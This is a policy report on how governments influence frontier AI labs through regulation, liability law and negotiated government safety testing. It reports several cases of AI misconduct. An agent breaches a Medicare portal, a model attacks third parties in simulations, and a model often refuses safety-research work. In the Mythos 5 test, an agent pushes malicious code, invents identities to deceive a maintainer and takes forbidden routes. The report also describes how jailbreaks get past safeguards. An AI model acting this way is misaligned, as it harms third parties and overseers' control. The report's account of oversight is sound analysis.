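| Case | Timing | Company's wording | Where it applied | Rival causes | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT | Service back two days before the main deadline | OpenAI credited its work with the Garante | Italy, Europe and one worldwide setting | Inquiries by other privacy regulators | Four weeks of Italian use |
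| South Korea and DeepSeek | Changes came during the inquiry | DeepSeek admitted neglecting Korean law | South Korea | Similar complaints elsewhere | Ten weeks of new downloads |
| Grok | Main change four days after the first block | xAI referred to places where the images are illegal | Partly worldwide, partly by country | Public anger, Ofcom, an inquiry in California | A popular feature |
| Canada and OpenAI | Promises two days after the meeting, but looser criteria months earlier | OpenAI credited ministers for the police contacts | Canada for the contacts, probably wider for the criteria | The shooting and press reports | Mostly staff time |

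South Korea can most clearly take credit for a change, because DeepSeek cited Korean law as its reason for changing its Korean service. Italy can take credit almost as clearly for ChatGPT's age check and objection form. No single government can take credit for the Grok safeguards. Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, but Britain was a more valuable market and could impose a much larger fine, and California's attorney general announced an investigation on the day of xAI's main concession. Canada can take credit for the police contacts and perhaps some of the other promises.

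### South Korea's AI Basic Act

These cases all relied on old laws or on ministers' threats. Of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, only South Korea and the EU have written binding duties for developers of general-purpose models into their own law. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, making it the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier models, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The EU, which is a bloc rather than a country, already had its duties in force.

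Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks while it builds and operates a system, to monitor for incidents and respond to them, and to send the results to the science minister. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article for ZDNet Korea, explains, the duty applies only to a system that meets all of these conditions:

1. its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total;
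2. it uses the most advanced AI technology;
3. it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

In September 2025 The Asia Business Daily reported that no model met the computing threshold, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* predicted that very few ever would. Outside estimates now put several American models above it, which weakens that criticism. The third condition may matter more, because a lab can argue that its safeguards make a serious effect unlikely.

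The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice that adds reporting deadlines. A developer would report within three months of the government confirming that a system is covered, within a month of a major change or a new risk, and within seven days of a serious incident. Schwab and colleagues point out that the act itself has no channel for reporting serious incidents, so the notice would fill a gap.

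South Korea's fine for foreign AI companies that fail to appoint a local representative is very small. A company must appoint one if, in the previous year, its total revenue was at least 1 trillion won, its AI services earned at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million Koreans a day used those services in the last three months. A company previously fined under one part of the act must also appoint one. The fine is 20 million won (roughly $14,000) however often the company offends, according to 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column by a Korean lawyer. That is 0.002% of revenue for a company with 1 trillion won. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

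Early compliance is about what one would expect from such a fine. By 7 August only Anthropic had completed the process, while Google was correcting its application and OpenAI had not finished, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026), another ZDNet Korea article. People in the industry told the outlet that companies already in regular contact with the ministry did not see the filing as urgent. The US International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advises American AI companies without a Korean office to check whether they need a representative, and the US government has not encouraged companies to resist.

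South Korea's consumer law may produce faster compliance. In November the country's Fair Trade Commission told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives under the e-commerce act by 21 January 2027. Platforms that miss the deadline may face an immediate investigation, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI could therefore have a formal contact for customer complaints before it has one for model safety.

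### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Schwab and colleagues studied how much binding law of this kind exists. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched gazettes, statute databases and ministry guidance in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. They found 101 relevant documents and coded each provision on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

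Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and 90 allow or require the organisation to assess itself. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with strict duties for developers, but none of the bills has passed. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

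The study is slightly inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but its findings list Article 30 of the Korean act as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the model's developer. The broader conclusion holds either way, since one exception in nineteen changes little.

The researchers also found that eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can enforce its findings. The Canadian institute that Solomon wanted to examine OpenAI's model has no enforcement powers. A Canadian expert told the researchers not to expect a general AI law in Canada, because the government's priority is commercialisation. If OpenAI also thought such a law was unlikely, Fraser's threat to regulate would have put less pressure on the company.

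The count leaves out voluntary commitments by companies, such as OpenAI's letter to Canada; court rulings, such as the judgment in Rome; and general laws with no provisions aimed at this kind of AI, such as the GDPR, which the Garante used. It also doesn't show whether anyone obeys the rules it includes. The study is therefore a good guide to how little AI-specific law binds developers, but it captures little of the pressure governments can apply without such law. For example, an expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there treat a ministry's guidance as an order, though an American lab with few staff in Tokyo may not.

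Australia could soon join South Korea. On 10 November 2026 its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced plans for a law for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. It would require independent evaluation of models, security controls during development and use, and rapid reporting of incidents, and a new regulator could impose significant penalties (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026). As 김 points out, the government has yet to decide which companies the law will cover and when it will start.

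### Whether the pressure reaches testing and development

The concessions in the four main cases were mostly changes an official could check by using the product, such as a warning, an age question or a refusal to edit a photograph. The regulators were responding to harm that was already visible, and most of the laws they used don't entitle them to inspect a lab's tests. The written rules are similarly skewed. Schwab and colleagues counted 90 prohibitions on particular uses of AI and only 24 on what a system can do.

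Privacy law is a partial exception because it covers the data a lab trains on. The Garante's order led OpenAI to let people keep their data out of training. But removing some people's data does very little to limit what a model can do in a cyberattack.

Australia's dispute with OpenAI was more closely related to testing and development. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. OpenAI had documented the break-in internally by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Nobody noticed the message until the next afternoon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in parliament, which also show that the prime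 minister's office did not learn of the break-in until nine days after the email.

Albanese then told Altman of his "extreme concern", according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the parliamentary committee. White reports that Kwon said OpenAI had begun reporting data security incidents immediately and had added a system to intervene at once if it finds that its agents can take unauthorised actions.

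Such a system would change how OpenAI runs agents inside the company, which Australian customers cannot see. But it is hard to credit Australia with this change, because OpenAI had already expanded its internal monitoring in August, before Australian officials knew about the Medicare incident. The faster reporting is easier to credit to Australia, since Kwon admitted to the committee that OpenAI should have told government officials directly.

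The incident also affected Australian policy, though less than it first appears. The government had set up an Office of AI on 15 July to draft a national standard. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the standard mainly in terms of data centres, energy, water and copyright, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that month that legislation would follow in early 2027. The break-in probably explains why the plan now includes reporting of security breaches and independent checks on frontier models, which The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) emphasises. If parliament passes the legislation, Australia would have a legal right to some of what Kwon offered voluntarily.

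### Whether a small market can act alone

South Korea and Canada won local changes that were easy for the companies to make, without help from other governments. No small country won a worldwide change by acting alone. Indonesia has about 285 million people but probably supplies a very small share of xAI's revenue, so xAI could easily have waited out its block of Grok if no other government had acted. The block mattered because other governments made the same demand that week, some with far larger penalties. Blocking Grok also did unusually little harm to the countries that did it, since people could quickly switch to a rival chatbot. Blocking Claude or ChatGPT would do much more harm to a country whose companies and hospitals depend on it.

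A government acting alone can improve its chances by making a demand that is specific and easy to check. The Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT with deadlines, so everyone could see whether OpenAI had met them, whereas Solomon accepted a letter with no dates. A ministry worried about how a lab tests its models could ask the lab to notify a named official within 24 hours whenever one of the lab's agents enters a system in that country without permission. The lab could agree to this without changing its models, and a late report would be easy to prove once the break-in came to light.

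## Making developers pay for harm done locally

A person harmed by an AI model can sue the lab that built it, even if no regulator has the staff or the political backing to act. The government writes the rules on who can sue, for which losses and with what evidence. A lab deciding how careful to be then has to consider expected damages as well as expected fines. For now the expected damages are small, because the law doesn't cover many of the losses AI is likely to cause and few injured people sue.

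### Suing a lab that is based abroad

Under fault-based liability, the injured person must show that the lab was careless, for example because it skipped a test that a competent developer would have run. Under strict liability, the lab pays if a defect in its product caused the harm, however careful the lab was. The difference matters for AI because outsiders can rarely see what a lab did. Around the start of 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a user's claim against the Chinese company behind a chatbot that had given him false information about a university. The court treated the chatbot as a service subject to fault-based liability and found that the company had taken reasonable care.

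The claimant first needs a court that has jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. Courts in many countries, including Germany, accept a claim against a foreign company if the harm happened on their territory. Canadian courts look for a "real and substantial connection" with the province, which a wrong committed there normally provides. Consumers in the EU can also sue at home over a contract with a company that directs its business at their country, wherever the company is based.

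The court then decides which country's law applies. In product cases, EU courts normally use the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the product was marketed there. A consumer in Lyon therefore keeps the protection of French law even if the terms of service choose Californian law.

The claimant may also be able to choose whom to sue, and the easiest defendant is usually the local business that deployed the model. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. But such an award affects the lab only if the business recovers the money from the lab or changes supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic serve many European customers through Irish subsidiaries, which gives claimants another possible defendant inside the EU.

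If a defendant doesn't pay a judgment, the claimant has to enforce it against the defendant's assets. A judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others, so a German claimant who wins at home against a lab's Irish subsidiary can pursue the subsidiary's assets in Ireland. To reach a lab's assets in San Francisco, the claimant needs a Californian court to recognise the judgment. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague convention on recognising judgments, but California's statute on foreign money judgments generally requires recognition if the judgment is final, the procedure was fair and the foreign court had jurisdiction over the lab. The statute excludes fines and penalties, so an injured person may be able to collect in California when a foreign regulator can't.

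### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets the EU's strict-liability rules for AI. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. Software is now a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The rules apply even to software supplied free of charge, if the supply is commercial. Open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

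Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the old directive to a reader who injured her skin by following its printed health advice. A lab could argue that a chatbot's dangerous advice about a medicine is also information. The claimant would reply that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. The claimant's argument seems better, but the new directive doesn't settle the question.

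Only people can claim, not companies, and only for these kinds of harm:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner used it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work

Lost money, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves qualify under the directive. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the directive against OpenAI over the July break-in, even if the new rules had already applied.

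A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so telling users that the model makes mistakes gives a lab little protection. The lab is also no less liable if a hacker exploited the defect.

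The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the lab to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the lab fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The lab can rebut any of these presumptions.

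A European Commission finding that a lab broke the AI Act could help people suing the lab, provided the court accepts that the Act's duties for general-purpose models are product safety rules.

Two defences matter most for frontier labs. The first applies if a lab proves that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available. Showing that the lab itself didn't know about the defect is not enough. Countries can depart from this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that keep it, including Germany, while Finland's draft law leaves it out. The second defence applies if the lab never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. It would probably cover an internal research model that broke out of a test in California and wiped a Belgian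 family's files, and the family would then have to rely on Belgium's ordinary law.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act obliges foreign labs to appoint a representative for their general-purpose models. A claimant could argue that this representative must pay for harm caused by a defective model, though its mandate may cover only regulatory tasks. A cautious representative will want the lab to agree to cover such claims before accepting the job.

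The claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Her right normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. Neither national law nor a contract can cap what she receives, whereas the old directive let countries limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products.

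### How many countries have adopted it

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), bringing the total to at least four. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill on 19 November, but the law would take effect on 1 January 2027, after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

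If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law consistently with the directive as far as they can. The claimant may also be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay, but that does little to change a lab's incentives.

The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market after 8 December. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it could argue that the old rules cover that model until the company substantially modifies it. Labs replace their models so often that this should matter less within a year.

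### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. It would have covered any loss that national law recognised, including discrimination and, in many countries, losses suffered by companies. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it wanted simpler rules and a more competitive European economy, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement on the text.

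People and companies whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on national fault-based laws, which differ in how much they help with evidence. These losses include damage to business data, stolen money and harm from models that labs are still testing. The last became prominent after the summer's break-ins. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026), Brando Benifei of the European Parliament discusses this gap in coverage and the case for a new European approach.

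The Parliament debated the question on 22 October. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But although the Act lets the Commission fine a lab, it gives the injured person no compensation. Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His support may make a narrow law easier to pass, though it would also give OpenAI a say in the law's limits.

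### An agent deletes a customer's files

Suppose a retired teacher in Cologne subscribes to an AI agent that organises her files. A Munich company launched it in January 2027 under its own brand, using a model from an American lab. She asks it to remove duplicate photographs. It deletes 30,000 family pictures and some films she had bought, and the deletion spreads to her online copy. A recovery firm restores most of the pictures for €1,500, and replacing the films costs €500.

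1. She can sue the Munich company as the manufacturer, because its name is on the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. She can also sue the lab as the maker of a defective component.
2. She shows the court her instruction, the missing files and the recovery bill. That should make her claim plausible enough for an order to disclose the agent's logs.
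3. Deleting the originals when asked to remove duplicates looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. It would also presume the causal link if the loss is typical of that defect.
4. The lab can argue that the fault lay in the Munich company's design, for example because it let the agent delete files without asking. If this succeeds, the company pays alone. Otherwise she can recover the full sum from either of them.

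The likely award is about €2,000. German law rarely compensates people for the sentimental value of lost property, so the pictures the firm couldn't restore would add little. If she had kept a separate backup and could restore everything for free, she would receive nothing for the data. A court might also reduce the award if it thought she had been negligent.

Neither the lab nor the company that builds on its model can use its terms of service to avoid paying the injured person, but the two can agree on who bears the cost. A lab with a strong bargaining position can require the companies that build on its model to reimburse it. Insurance may cover part of the remaining cost, and Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product liability and cyber policies include software and lost data. Some insurers are limiting their coverage, however, and standard exclusions for generative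 AI became available for American general liability policies in January 2026.

If the agent had deleted an architect's drawings instead, the directive would not apply, because she used them for work. She would have to rely on her contract, which may limit damages to a few months' fees. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### What the payouts would amount to

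A lab's expected payout is the number of people harmed, multiplied by the share who claim, their chance of winning and the average award. The table compares the expected payouts from three possible incidents with Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion for the third quarter of 2026. All the inputs are assumptions, including an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| | Lost data, separate claims | Lost data, group action | Deaths |
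|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share who claim | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of winning | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Average award | €2,000 | €2,000 | €300,000 |
| Expected payout | €1.2 million | €10.8 million | €16.2 million |
| Time Anthropic takes to earn it | 11 minutes | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |

Few people will go to court over €2,000, so group actions matter a great deal. EU law already lets approved consumer organisations bring them on behalf of many people. Even so, a $30 million safeguard would pay for itself through avoided data claims only if it spared this loss to about 24,000 people who would have sued as a group, or about 217,000 who would have sued separately.

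A lab may, however, fear having to disclose its internal test results in a lawsuit more than paying a few million euros, and it may settle or fix a product to avoid disclosure. Governments that want liability to influence labs should therefore consider disclosure rules as carefully as the size of awards. These rules may differ between countries. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's draft law would let courts order companies to compile new documents, while Finland's would not let courts enforce disclosure with fines.

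### Court cases in 2025 and 2026

Courts outside the United States have so far mostly ordered AI companies to stop certain practices. No such court is widely known to have awarded damages against a frontier lab over a safety failure.

In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. This was a reputation case, and xAI could comply by suppressing one statement. A damages award would also have been hard to collect in America, where a 2010 federal law bars courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech protections.

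In March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of breach. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online abuse, had requested the order. xAI had already announced its own restrictions in January, so the order did not prompt them, but it made it more expensive for xAI to let them fail in the Netherlands.

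The Tumbler Ridge shooting led Canadian ministers to press OpenAI for changes, and it also led victims' families to sue the company for damages. The family of a badly wounded girl sued in British Columbia in March 2026, and families of several victims sued in California the next month. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at a little under C$500,000, while American courts can award far more. Suing in California also avoids having to get a Canadian judgment recognised there.

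The best evidence that lawsuits change products comes from the host country. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a week later OpenAI announced parental controls, a safeguard on a released product, and it launched them for users generally in September. Public anger and the interest of US regulators probably also contributed. Foreign users benefited from the controls without their governments doing anything.

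### Whether liability can price the risk

Supporters of liability argue that it works even if the government doesn't understand the technology. A regulator has to decide which tests a lab should run, while a court only has to decide, after harm occurs, whether the product was defective and what the harm cost. A lab that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows far more about its models than any ministry does. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has this advantage when companies know more than regulators, but loses it when companies can't pay for all the harm or are unlikely to be sued. Frontier labs do know more than regulators, but victims often have little reason to sue, and the worst harms could exceed anything a lab could pay.

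Slow courts weaken the incentive, much as slow fines do. The managers who released a model may have left the lab by the time a judge rules. Expected damages can still influence a company, since its lawyers and insurers can act before a judgment. But they need past awards to estimate the cost, and there are hardly any.

Causation may be even harder to prove. The teacher in Cologne knows which agent deleted her photographs, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used a model, or whose model it was. Presumptions do little to help a claimant who can't name a defendant.

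British Columbia dealt with a similar difficulty in 2000 by passing a law that let it sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers, using statistics about the whole population instead of evidence about each patient. Canada's provinces and other claimants took about 25 years to win a settlement of C$32.5 billion, which a court approved in 2025. A similar law could let a government recover the cost of AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals, but AI companies would have good grounds to resist splitting the cost by market share when some models have much weaker safeguards than others.

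Liability is least effective at deterring catastrophes. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a lab has no more financial reason to prevent a million deaths than to prevent a smaller disaster that would also bankrupt it. Insurers can't cover the rest if they can't estimate the risk or survive the loss. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for new AI risks at no more than $300 million. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that labs pay for the risk before a disaster happens. But courts in many countries don't award punitive damages, and California might treat a very large foreign award as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

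International conventions on nuclear power make a reactor's operator strictly liable up to a limit and require it to carry insurance, with public money covering some of the rest. A government could similarly require insurance from AI labs that sell in its market, which would give insurers a reason to inspect the labs' safety practices. But small countries would struggle to make a lab buy insurance that it can't get at a reasonable price.

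Much of the harm may also fall in countries where victims have no realistic way to claim damages. If criminals in one country use an American model to attack hospitals in Kenya, a German strict-liability law doesn't help the patients. The lab will consider the damages it expects to pay in Germany, but it will pay nothing for most of the harm.

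## Negotiating access for government safety testers

Fines and damages usually come after the harm, but a government that tests a model itself may learn of a danger while the lab can still act on it. Most outside governments have no right to test models, so they have to negotiate for access. Britain has probably done this more successfully than any other. Its AI Security Institute can't compel a lab to do anything, but Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models with their filters switched off and read the reasoning the models produce before they answer.

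### How a testing agreement works

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies made a non-binding agreement that states should help test new frontier models before and after release. UK AISI, an institute within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says on its blog that it had begun testing models before release by February 2024.

Written agreements came later, usually as memoranda of understanding, which a minister or senior official signs with the company and no court will enforce. OpenAI signed one with the British government in July 2025. Google DeepMind agreed a research memorandum with the institute that December, and Microsoft announced a partnership in May 2026. The published texts are broad, so the two sides still have to settle details such as which model the testers get and for how long.

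A lab can share several versions of the same model. Testers need a version without filters to measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker, and the version customers will use to check whether the filters work. Sometimes they get an early copy, as in 2025, when UK AISI tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A lab may keep changing a model after taking a snapshot, so a reassuring result doesn't fully apply to the released product.

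The institute gets much more access than a customer does. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that, as a "trusted testing partner", the institute can disable the classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a later study of eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues also had each model's full chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Labs generally keep the weights on their own servers, so they can end this access at any time.

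Testers send their findings directly to the lab, normally before they publish anything, so that the lab can fix a weakness before attackers learn of it. As a result, the public learns less and has to wait longer. The British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, but published their results four weeks after the release. Some material never becomes public. When the institute and Anthropic studied the same test records in 2026, they agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full text and a larger group could read a redacted version.

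If a lab ignores a finding, the institute can't fine it or stop the release. It can warn ministers and the intelligence agencies, tell partner governments or publish what it found. Publishing is its strongest option but is risky, because a lab that feels ambushed can decline to share its next model.

### What the institute offers in return

Labs have their own testers, so a government needs to offer something they lack. The institute runs the same tests on models from competing labs, so it can tell OpenAI how its safeguards compare with Anthropic's without revealing how either set works. It has also built up skills that are scarce outside the labs. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

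A government also knows things it can't tell the public. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and knows how hostile states attack networks. Government weapons scientists can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help someone make it. Even if the scientists can't explain their judgement, the lab learns which answers to block.

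A lab also gains credibility from the institute's tests. It can mention them in the documents it publishes with a model, and a bank or a foreign ministry will trust them more than the lab's own assurance. The institute has tried to limit this by stressing that it is not a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe, but a customer who reads "tested by the UK government" may well miss the distinction.

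A small country would struggle to match all this. By May 2024, about six months after its launch, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Working with the institute would cost less. Australia's institute signed an agreement with it in May 2026 to share research findings and testing methods, and Germany issued a joint statement with Britain the next month. Governments can test models with published weights without any agreement, and the British and American institutes have jointly tested one, the Chinese model Kimi K3.

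### Findings that led to changes

The clearest results concern jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to bypass a model's restrictions. A "universal" jailbreak works on nearly any forbidden request.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had spent several months testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse. The institute had sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI said that it had responded by making engineering fixes and training its classifiers further. Anthropic gave a similar account the same week. One universal jailbreak had hidden harmful exchanges from Anthropic's classifiers by disguising the text, and Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The American testing body found a way to take over a ChatGPT Agent user's session that worked about half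 the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Safeguards appear to have improved over this period, according to the institute's own figures. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, roughly a fortyfold increase. They still broke every system they tested. The institute can't take credit for all of the improvement, because the labs were building stronger filters anyway. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of safeguards, because in February 2026 the institute published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

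These fixes do well on the tests for whether a demand caused a change. Both companies named the institute as the source of the findings. The fixes also protected users everywhere, whereas Italy and South Korea mostly won changes for their own residents. The labs gave up little beyond engineers' time.

The labs also didn't wait for fixes before releasing models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that testers had found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection and that it was still working on a patch. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

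Influence on how models behave is harder to trace than influence on their filters. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) reports tests of four models that found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but two of the models, including an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help with such research. UK AISI reports far fewer refusals in later tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have acted on the earlier result, but it also uses its models for safety research and would have noticed the refusals itself.

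On 28 September 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked uninvolved third parties in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. On the same day OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a closely related fault. OpenAI probably saw the British result before publication, which makes the institute a more plausible influence on the decision than any foreign regulator. However, the institute had tested a different model, so the shared date shows only that both organisations were worried about the same problem.

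### Releases that went ahead without the promised access

The Bletchley promise was slow to take effect. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading labs had not yet given the institute a model before release. Non-profit testers had little more access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, had examined GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

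The best-known dispute is over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model publicly on 25 March 2025 with an "experimental" label and no safety documentation. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which critics said lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. It said it was honouring its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the institute.

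The wording of the Seoul commitments gave Google a better defence than the letter acknowledged. Signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by their "home governments". A footnote defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. The text therefore gave Britain no right to test Gemini before release. The parliamentarians had a stronger argument about openness, because signatories had also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, and Google published no such explanation for weeks.

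Google handled its next major release, Gemini 3, differently. At the launch in November 2025, it announced that it had given the institute early access, and it signed the research memorandum a few weeks later. The letter may have helped, since Google has a large office in London and has reason to avoid another letter. But Google had also signed the EU's Code of Practice in the meantime, and the Code requires outside evaluation by default. Both British pressure and European rules gave Google reason to allow outside testing, and people outside the company cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

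An agreement should define release as the first day that anyone outside the company and its contractors can use the model, because a company may call a model "experimental" even when millions of people can use it.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Deep access also carries risks for the government that gets it. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running on Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The maintainer had already refused the code, and the institute has found no evidence of harm.

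The agents were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did to measure a model's full capabilities. No model broke out of its test environment, since the institute had provided the internet connection. In some runs, the instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended route. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in seven of ten Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden route. But some agents misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

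The institute published an account within a week and accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. It also had no system designed to monitor a test while it ran.

The institute and Anthropic each published a fuller analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The company was unusually blunt for one writing about its own product, describing the model's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

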